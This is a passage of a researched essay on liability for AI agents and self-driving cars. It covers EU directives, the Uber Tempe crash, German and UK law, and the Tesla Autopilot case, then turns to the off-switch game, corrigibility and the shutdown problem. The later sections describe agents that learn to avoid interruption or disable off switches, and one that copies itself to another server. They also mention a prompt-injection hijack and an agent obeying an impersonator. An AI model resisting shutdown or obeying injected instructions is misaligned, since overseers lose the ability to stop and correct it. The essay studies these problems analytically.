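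Someone would also have to calculate the 80 and the 90. This would be easier for software than for cars, because an expert with good logs could rerun the agent a thousand times with and without each precaution. But the expert would need the exact version of the model and a copy of the wholesaler's booking system as it was that night. The provider may be the only one that has that version of the model, and it has an interest in the result. The method also measures what the parties could have done, while Parliament defined control by what they did. A court that considered only their actions would have to compare writing a reordering rule with training a model, and there is no common unit for measuring the two.

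The bakery would not have had to wait for the answer, though, because Parliament allowed operators to claim against one another only after the victim had been fully compensated.

The rule might also have discouraged some operators from adding controls. Suppose accidents involving a high-risk system, for which operators are liable even if they were careful, cost €100,000 a year, and the frontend operator's share is 30 percent, or €30,000. The operator then adds ways to intervene, which halve the accidents and their cost. If the new controls raise its share to 50 percent, it owes €25,000 a year, which is less than before. But if they raise its share to 70 percent, it owes €35,000, even though the system is much safer. No court ever applied the rule, so it is unknown whether judges would have counted safety controls against operators in this way.

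### The directive that replaced the proposal, and its withdrawal

The resolution was a request to the Commission, which proposed a weaker measure, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. The directive kept national fault rules but made them easier for victims to use, and it did not divide liability by share of control. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and could have presumed causation under certain conditions.

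In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally did so in October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The announcement came soon after the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

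Parliament was divided. Its internal market committee considered the directive premature and unnecessary. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on it, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", as Kroet (2025) reported. The main objection to having no European rule is that each country will write its own, so a firm selling the same agent in 27 countries may face 27 sets of rules.

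In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) shared that worry but thought adopting the directive unchanged would be even worse. Victims would have had to prove a lot to benefit from its presumptions, so he expected courts to fall back on familiar national rules, and the directive would have made a better law harder to pass. He proposed strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator answerable to the victim. That operator would be the entity that controls the system and benefits economically from it, much as in 2020, and it could pass on the cost through insurance, prices and claims against its suppliers. The victim would then not have to find out who caused what. But if a firm directs an agent and a provider keeps updating it, somebody would still have to decide which of them is the operator. As an alternative,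 Bertolini suggested using the AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer.

### Control through software updates

The law that did pass, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable without fault for damage from defective products, and it counts software as a product. According to its preamble, AI providers are manufacturers, whether customers install the software or use it over the internet. Products that reach the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the Union's 1985 rules, and each country has to pass its own statute by that date. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

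Under the directive, a manufacturer has control when it supplies or modifies software or other components, or authorises someone else to do so. It also has control when it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". This is a capacity test, so a provider that could issue an update has control even if it has never issued one. The ability to update an agent differs slightly from the ability to interrupt it, but the two are nearly the same when the agent runs on the provider's own servers.

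Control alone does not make the provider liable. The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts presume a defect in some cases, for instance if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Such rules could include a duty to build in a means of stopping the product.

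Control changes how long the provider is liable for new defects. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the product is still within their control and the defect comes from its software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety.

Suppose a provider releases an agent in January 2027. In March, researchers publish a new way to hijack it with instructions hidden in web pages. The provider could fix the weakness within a day but waits until May, and in April a hijacked agent deletes a customer's family photographs. The provider cannot use the fact that the weakness was unknown in January as a defence, and the hijacker's part in the damage does not reduce the provider's liability. The preamble states that manufacturers have no duty to supply updates, but a provider that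 holds back a necessary one may have to pay for the resulting damage. The provider is not liable if the owner fails to install an update it has supplied, though this exception is of little use to a provider that updates the agent on its own servers.

The test also does not depend on how much time there is to intervene. Under it, a provider has as much control over an agent that does its damage in four seconds as over one that takes a week. That makes sense for a defect, because the provider could have tested and corrected the agent in the months before the accident.

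A provider still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the best knowledge available while the provider controlled the product. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted to deny this defence where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur, as with systems that learn. The Union kept the defence, though countries may remove it for certain kinds of product. Yet the preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Courts will have to reconcile this statement with the defence when an agent behaves in a way that no test had revealed.

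A manufacturer that gave up the ability to update its software would no longer be liable for defects that arise later, but software that nobody can repair may be defective from the start. A provider that runs the model itself cannot plausibly give up that ability. A company that sells a model for customers to download can't change their copies but can offer them a new version, and the definition of control does not settle whether that is enough. Free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity is exempt.

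### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. Compensation has no upper limit, and manufacturers cannot exclude their liability by contract.

Neither the bakery nor the catering firm would receive anything under the directive. Even if the baker traded in her own name, the missing flour would be a purely financial loss, as are the 140 mistaken orders, and the directive leaves such losses to national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, which will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It contrasts this with the bank JPMorgan, which leaves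 customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. The Union has adopted a capacity test that suits software well but does not cover the damage a purchasing agent is most likely to do.

The directive also has no general rule for operators, so a firm that merely uses an agent isn't liable under it. A firm that substantially modifies an agent outside the provider's control, and sells it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Writing a reordering rule would hardly qualify, but retraining the model for a new purpose might. In other cases the operator's liability depends on national law, such as the French rules on custody.

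Bertolini doubts that product liability makes products much safer. He finds no evidence that the 1985 directive increased investment in safety, though safety regulation and concern for reputation did. Few victims sued under the directive, and fewer won. If the new directive works the same way, providers will keep their agents safe mainly for other reasons, such as regulation and reputation, and the directive's definition of control will have less effect on safety than on the few claims that reach court.

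The argument over a separate AI liability law resumed in 2026, after agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a parliamentary debate in October. The Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari also argued there that the Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. The Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba wanted the withdrawn directive back, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability law that covers testing and development.

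Van Sparrentak has the stronger argument, at least on testing. Regulators can fine a company under the AI Act, but a fine does not compensate the people the company harmed. The product liability directive may not help them either, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Somebody harmed by a model that its developer is still testing may therefore have to rely on national law, even though the developer can change the model or switch it off at any time.

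## Safety drivers and remote supervisors of automated vehicles

In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. She could have interrupted the system at any moment by braking, steering or pressing a red knob, and her job was to do so in an emergency. She was the only person prosecutors charged.

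### Six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It was night, but the street was lit.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down at the centre console |
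| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The label switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | The brakes are still held back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
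| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The software discarded its record of Herzberg's movements whenever it changed her label, so it kept treating her as a stationary object or as one moving along the next lane. Uber's engineers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers to expect them.

Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms, and the driver got no warning during the delay. After it, the car would brake hard only if this would avoid the collision altogether, not merely to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and in 17 of them the car missed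 her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

Uber was relying on Vasquez instead. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. But the alarm came a fifth of a second before impact, so she had to notice that the car was failing without waiting for a warning.

Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor oversight of its drivers as a contributing one. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though they showed 18 drivers breaking the phone rules in under a year. Vasquez had completed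 the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable.

### The driver as crumple zone

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and gave no reasons. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith said in Stanford CIS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* that her letter "doesn't exonerate Uber". Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced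 her to three years of supervised probation, as Billeaud (2023) reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*.

Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, used the case to illustrate a wider pattern, which she named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human nearest the machine absorbs the blame despite having had little control over the machine, which protects the technology's reputation. Her main historical example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the indirect reading was wrong. Elish expects self-driving cars to produce more such cases because people are bad at taking control at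 the last moment in an emergency. She writes about how the public assigns blame, though she thinks these perceptions can influence the law.

The prosecutor at the sentencing, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Vasquez had taken that job and trained for three weeks, but she was not watching. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she had the information she needed, because nothing blocked her view of Herzberg. She was also paid to stop the car when necessary, whereas the riders near Boston who walked past the escalator's stop button had no such job.

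This is a good argument that Vasquez was responsible. She had real control for long enough to use it, so the first half of Elish's definition doesn't fit her well. But it doesn't excuse Uber, which had put one person in a job that people are known to do badly, then disabled the automatic braking that might have made up for her lapse. One of her lawyers told the judge that with no second employee in the car, a crash would happen eventually. Her lawyers also said that she had been looking at Uber's own messaging program on a work phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. If so, Uber contributed to the distraction as well, although the NTSB had concluded that she was looking at her personal phone.

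Vasquez was answerable more because she had promised to use the power to interrupt than because she had that power, but her promise can't excuse the company that designed the job around it.

### Germany: a supervisor who can stop the car and a keeper who pays

Since July 2021, German law has allowed cars to operate without a driver in specified areas, provided that a technical supervisor can deactivate them from outside (Library of Congress, 2021). The statute defines this supervisor as a natural person who can switch the vehicle off while it is operating and approve its manoeuvres (Bundesministerium der Justiz).

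The supervisor does not have to watch the car all the time. According to the law firm Oppenhoff (2021), the job is to respond to the car's signals. This means that nobody has to keep watching a machine that almost never fails, but also that the supervisor can do little about a sudden danger. A remote supervisor of Uber's car would have received the first signal a fifth of a second before the crash. The car therefore has to be able to reach safety on its own. Simmons & Simmons' *New German draft law on autonomous driving* summarised a draft under which a car that lost its connection would put itself into a minimum-risk state. A car would also refuse any manoeuvre ordered by the supervisor that would endanger other people on the road.

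The injured person's claim doesn't depend on any of this. Under Germany's earlier rules on automated driving, Ashurst explained, the vehicle's keeper is liable regardless of fault, while a driver is liable only for fault. The new law kept the keeper's strict liability, and the keeper must also buy insurance that covers the technical supervisor's liability. A 2026 paper from the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, lists the supervisor as a new liable party in addition to the keeper.

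A supervisor who misses a signal may therefore be at fault, but the victim can recover from the keeper without proving fault, and an insurer pays in either case. This resembles the rule for escaped animals, under which a keeper pays for damage done by a horse she could not have stopped. The drawback is that a private owner's insurance pays first for the software's errors, even though she may have no influence over the software. Her insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and is better equipped to do so than an injured pedestrian.

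### Britain: immunity until the car asks for help

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the person who is still in the car. In 2025 ministers set a target of bringing it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

The Act defines a *user-in-charge* as somebody in the vehicle who is in a position to drive but isn't driving, because an authorised self-driving feature is on. While it is on, she generally commits no offence through the way the car drives, such as by speeding or running a red light, even though she could have braked. A test based on her capacity to intervene would make her answerable for the whole journey, and Parliament rejected that.

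Her immunity ends if she takes control, or if the car issues a *transition demand* (a request to take over within a set period) and the period runs out. From then on she has a driver's responsibilities, whether or not she has taken control. To qualify for authorisation, a car with this feature must give her a signal she can perceive and enough time to respond. It must also drive safely in the meantime and remain safe if she never responds. The law therefore holds her responsible for failing to intervene only after she has had a warning and a fair chance to act on it.

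Responsibility for the driving passes to the *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or the software developer. Regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation if its cars drive unsafely. It can also be prosecuted for giving regulators false safety information or withholding information they need. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Injured people claim from the car's insurer under a separate 2018 statute, and the insurer can then claim against whoever was at fault.

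This arrangement would not have protected Vasquez, because it covers only users of authorised features, and the safety driver of a test car remains its driver. It also creates an odd incentive, because a user who sees danger and takes the wheel loses the immunity she would have kept by sitting still. This hardly matters in a car, since she will want to avoid the crash for her own sake, but the owner of a purchasing agent has less reason to step in when the loss would fall on a bakery.

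### A third of the fault for Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a car that a human was supposed to supervise constantly. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, leaving most of the fault with McGee.

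The verdict against Tesla was $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The other $43 million was Tesla's share of the compensation, so the jury must have valued the total loss at about $130 million. Under Florida's rules, a defendant in such a case generally pays only its own share, so the victims bear the shortfall if the driver cannot pay his. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal would have let victims claim the full compensation from either party.

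The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked a geofence to stop drivers using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) argues in Tesla's defense that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that everybody knew an Autopilot driver had to stay ready to intervene. It also argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for objects beside the road might have caused other crashes by stopping cars for no reason.

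The point about the accelerator is strong because it means McGee was using his control, and using it badly, so he would be liable under an exercise test as well as a capacity test. The point about readiness is weaker. The Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* quotes a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to be staged. A company that markets the human as a formality is poorly placed to rely on him as its main safeguard. Tesla also had the means to check whether the driver was paying attention.

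The division of fault isn't final. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Electrek reported that a Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, and that the state's attorney general had made overlapping arguments to the appeal court. Even if the verdict stands, it won't show how the jury arrived at 33 percent rather than 20 or 50.

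### Levels of autonomy for agents

Engineers grade automated vehicles on a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, she may stop watching but must take over when the car alerts her. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within a defined area. Lawmakers find the levels useful for assigning responsibility because they indicate who has to be ready to intervene.

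In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a similar scale for software, with five levels defined by the user's role. At the lowest level she directs the work herself, at the fourth she approves certain actions, and at the highest she only observes but can trigger an emergency stop. They suggested basing certificates on the scale, but it could also be used to assign liability. The user would be liable for mistakes at the levels where she is supposed to catch them. At the highest level the provider would be liable, unless the agent had asked the user for help and given her time to respond.

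This would appeal to the catering firm because a provider could not sell an agent that works while its owner sleeps and then blame her for not supervising it. The provider would have to answer for the bakery's flour, while the owner might remain responsible for the 140 mistaken orders, as under the French division of custody.

But levels can be unclear even for cars. The Arizona State Law Journal classes Uber's test car as Level 3, which suggests a driver waiting for a request to take over, but Uber's rules required Vasquez to watch the road throughout. She has a decent defence if she is judged as a Level 3 driver, because the request came too late for anyone to act on it, but almost none if she is judged by the job Uber gave her. Whoever chooses the level could therefore shift the liability. Choosing a level would be even harder for AI agents, because the same agent may ask before it pays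 an invoice but cancel a reservation without asking. It would make more sense to assign a level to each permission than to the whole product.

The bigger difference is that a car's automation level applies only on particular roads. German law authorises driverless operation within a geographically defined area of public road, and Uber's software engaged only on routes the company had mapped. Inspectors can go to those roads and see how the car performs. An AI purchasing agent may use a wholesaler's booking system that neither the agent's provider nor any regulator has seen, and the wholesaler can redesign it overnight.

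An operator can build a partial substitute for the road map by listing the sites an agent may visit and the sums it may spend. That would contain many failures, but not the bakery's, because the agent cancelled the flour order on an approved wholesaler's site. The limits would also have to cover actions, for instance by letting the agent place orders but not change or cancel anybody else's. The comparison with a Level 4 car is reasonable within limits that tight, but not for an agent with unrestricted browser access and a general instruction to keep the shelves full, because nobody can test in advance the conditions under which that agent is supposed to be safe.

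It is also unclear who should do the grading, because an AI agent has no fixed location. A car on a German road needs German approval, but a British firm may run an agent on Irish servers to buy from a French wholesaler. European courts usually apply the liability law of the country where the damage occurs, so the bakery would know which rules govern its claim, but the provider still wouldn't know which country's regulator had to approve the agent beforehand.

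Germany's keeper rule would transfer to software more easily than the automation levels would, because it depends on who runs the agent rather than where the agent works. It would require a register of keepers, as well as insurers willing to cover them. Car insurers set premiums using decades of crash records, but nobody has comparable records for purchasing agents, so the first premiums would be partly guesswork.

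## The off-switch game and the design of interruptible agents

German law assumes that a driverless car will switch off when its technical supervisor tells it to. Designers of AI agents can't assume this, because an agent can usually do more to achieve its goal by staying on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that has a goal and can plan can resist being stopped even without a survival instinct. Whether its owner could have stopped it therefore depends partly on how its designers built it.

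### A game with three moves

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a simple case in which a robot is considering an action and a human has an off switch that the robot could disable. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to press the switch or let it go ahead. It tries to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

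Suppose the catering firm's purchasing agent is considering a discounted bulk order of cream. The agent estimates a 60% chance that the order will gain the firm €1,000 and a 40% chance that the cream will spoil and the firm will lose €1,200. The owner knows which will happen because she knows how many events she has booked.

| The agent's move | Good order (0.6) | Bad order (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
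| Act at once | +10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the informed owner | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting beats acting by 4.8, the average loss the owner prevents by stopping bad orders. An agent built to serve her interests therefore has no reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two moves, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

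Real owners make mistakes, so suppose she errs with probability *p*, blocking good orders and approving bad ones equally often. Waiting then yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *p*) − 0.4 × 12 × *p*, or 6 − 10.8*p*. This is more than 1.2 only if *p* is below about 0.44. If she errs more often than that, the agent serves her better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

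Whether the agent does better to wait for its owner also depends on its confidence. If it puts the chance of a good order at 95 percent, acting yields 8.9 and waiting yields 9.5 − 10.1*p*, where *p* is the chance that the owner errs. It therefore does better to bypass any owner who errs more than about 6 percent of the time. If it is certain the order is good, it does better to bypass an owner who has any chance of erring. An overconfident agent is therefore hard to correct, even though it is trying to help. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error.

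### What the switch is worth

The game suggests that, in law too, the value of an off switch depends on what the person holding it knows. The switch is worth 4.8 to the catering firm if the owner knows her bookings. If she is asleep and the agent goes ahead unless it hears from her, waiting yields the same 1.2 as acting, so the switch is worth nothing. If she presses it at random half the time, waiting yields only 0.6, and the firm would be better off without a switch. A court that asked only whether she had a switch would treat all three cases alike. Britain's rule for automated vehicles avoids this mistake by requiring that the user be warned before she is held responsible for failing to take over.

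The model assumes that the human answers at once and that waiting doesn't reduce the value of the action. If the discount on the cream expires at midnight and makes up more than 8 of the 10 that a good order is worth, the agent does better to order at once than to wait until morning for even a perfectly informed owner. The faster an agent works, the more often waiting will be the worse choice.

The off-switch game also leaves out third parties such as the bakery. The robot and the human in the game both care only about the human's interests, so an owner who knew exactly what the agent was about to do might still let it cancel the bakery's flour reservation because her own firm needed the flour. A good switch held by a well-informed person protects third parties only if that person has a reason to care about their losses, which liability can provide.

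### Agents that learn from interruptions

Agents that learn by trial and error can learn to avoid interruptions without understanding what an off switch is. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore averages only 0.5 points, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody intended to teach it that. A robot could learn to disable its off switch in the same way. It could also learn to seek interruptions if they were often followed by a reward, such as being carried to its charger.

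Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. The learning algorithm must then keep the forced action from distorting its estimates of how good each action is. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already does this because it updates its estimates using the best action available next, whatever the robot actually does. A similar algorithm called Sarsa uses the action the robot takes next, so a forced stop lowers its estimates of the actions that led up to it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

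*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient, one such method, as not safely interruptible unless modified. This matters for language models because developers mostly use policy-gradient methods when they train them by reinforcement learning.

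Even for Q-learning, the guarantee has conditions. The robot must be able to explore its whole environment indefinitely, and the button must fail sometimes at first, with its reliability rising gradually towards certainty. Otherwise the robot may never learn enough about the situations in which people stop it. These conditions are acceptable in a simulator but not in a warehouse. However, Orseau and Armstrong showed that even an idealised agent, able to learn any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible, so high intelligence doesn't by itself rule out safe interruption.

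Scheduled stops remained an open problem. An agent that shuts down at two every morning should finish or secure its work beforehand, so it has to plan for the stop without trying to avoid it.

A commercial purchasing agent usually doesn't retrain its model while it works, so it would not learn during that time to avoid being stopped by its owner. The risk arises later, if the provider trains the next version on records of interrupted sessions. In that case, the provider chooses the training algorithm and decides how to score those sessions.

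### The shutdown problem

Agents that plan ahead raise a harder problem. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) looks for a utility function, the numerical score an agent tries to maximise, that would make the agent willing to accept correction, or "corrigible". The utility function has to meet five requirements. The agent should do its job unless somebody presses its shutdown button, and should shut down if they do. It should not prevent people from pressing the button or cause them to press it, and it should build other agents only if they obey the button too.

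The obvious way to make an agent interruptible is to give it one score for doing its job and another for shutting down when somebody presses the button, but this works only if the two scores match. The agent gains by keeping people away from the button if the shutdown score is too low, and by making them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming, if the score is too high. Matching the scores is difficult because the score the agent expects from its job keeps changing.

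Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) had suggested making the agent indifferent to being shut down instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, an agent that is shut down receives compensation equal to the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The agent then gives up nothing to protect the button or to press it. One of the two flaws they found is that the agent won't make even a tiny effort to ensure that machines it builds obey the button, because the compensation makes up for any resulting loss.

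The other flaw is that the agent can gain by arranging its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 from watching the toss. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the compensation for a press is 10. With the arm, the agent gets 10 however the coin lands, so it builds the arm.

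*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows more generally that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across the class of decision problems the paper studies.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that apply to a wider class of agents. (In this literature, an agent "prefers" something if it acts as if it did.) Under modest conditions, an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the opposite will try to get them to press it. A safe agent would have no preference either way, but the second theorem shows why a useful agent would probably have one.

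Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. It may shut down early or late, and in either case it may have found zero to five facts. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. Suppose its preferences are also consistent and complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Then it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of an early shutdown with a late one, so it has a reason to interfere with the shutdown button in at least 30.

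According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to interfere with its shutdown. An agent that would give up 50 facts now to find 101 later would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. Customers want a purchasing agent that can tell a good offer from a slightly better one and plan a month's stock, but these abilities also make an agent harder to stop.

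Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that we can learn much from such theorems about how agents would respond to an actual request to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone but drops it when told to. A request to stop likewise gives an agent evidence that something may be wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would take it into account. He argues that even an agent that often misjudges what people want would probably respond to an emphatic warning that it was about to cause a catastrophe.

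That is plausible for catastrophes, which are his subject, but liability law mostly deals with smaller losses. An agent that would stop to avoid a disaster might still finish an order when the only sign of trouble is a short message telling it to stop, because the message doesn't show that finishing would do much harm.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to penalise agents during training for interfering with the button. Thornley objects that trainers can't cover every method of interference. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still mislead the person who holds it, build a decoy, or copy itself to another server. Trainers can't yet tell whether the agent has learned a general aversion to interference or only a list of forbidden tricks, or whether a large enough reward would override the aversion. But an imperfect aversion can still prevent many of a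 provider's ordinary losses, so the objection is weaker for a purchasing agent than for an agent that could do irreversible, large-scale damage.

"The Off-Switch Game" suggests keeping agents uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that an agent that is too uncertain produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. If the agent can learn about people's wishes in other ways, it might also disable the switch and gather that information itself before deciding. Soares and colleagues add that uncertainty about details isn't enough. An agent told to maximise human satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

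Another remedy is to give the agent *incomplete preferences*, so that it ranks outcomes with the same shutdown time but has no preference between stopping early and stopping late. This differs from indifference, because someone indifferent between a job in Lyon and a job in Montreal would choose Lyon if it paid ten euros more a month, while someone torn between them could remain just as torn. An agent with such preferences would not start to resist a shutdown merely because it could discover one more fact by staying on. Thornley's second theorem does not apply to this agent, because the theorem assumes that preferences are complete.

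Thorstad describes training results that Cullen and colleagues published in 2026. They trained agents to collect coins on a small grid where pressing a button delayed the shutdown. The reward encouraged the agents to vary how long they ran and to collect as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that this agent will often pass up large gains. Suppose it can collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100, but the agent with incomplete preferences chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5. Operators may not mind this loss much, since the agent gives up only the coins it could have gained by postponing its own shutdown, and many operators would prefer to make that decision themselves. The loss matters more when the agent's job requires it to keep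 running, as when a delivery robot is crossing a road. A small grid is also much simpler than the websites a purchasing agent uses.

A stricter design gives the stop command absolute priority. The agent first checks which of its options obey the command, and considers its task only when choosing among those. Perez says that Benavoli and colleagues proved in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that an ordinary utility scale can't express this rule, because the penalty for evading a stop would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. With a finite penalty, a large enough reward would make disobedience worthwhile.

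An agent that always obeys a shutdown command can also cause problems. Benavoli and colleagues accept that everything around the agent must be able to cope with a sudden halt. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the command arrives while it is controlling heavy machinery on a building site. They also warn that an agent that puts staying stoppable above everything else might use its resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. The agent may also obey the wrong person, so giving the command absolute priority is only as safe as the method for checking who gave it. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to the owner's.

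A more radical proposal is to build agents whose goal is to be shut down. In a version by Vincent Conitzer that Perez describes, shutdown is the agent's main goal and useful work comes second. An agent too weak to reach its off switch works, while one strong enough to escape its restraints switches itself off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) likewise presents such agents as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised, is that an agent unable to reach its switch may do harm so that people will press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* contends that this problem is not so serious. But from an injured person's point of view, this is about the worst incentive an agent could have, because hurting people would help it achieve its goal.

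None of these remedies is complete, and Perez concludes that stopping an agent must depend on controls it can't alter, such as the power to revoke its passwords. Such controls reduce the need for the agent to cooperate but don't eliminate it, since an agent that looks for ways around one control may find ways around others.

### Who decides whether an agent can be interrupted

Current AI models obey most requests to stop, but no model that Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested obeyed in every situation.

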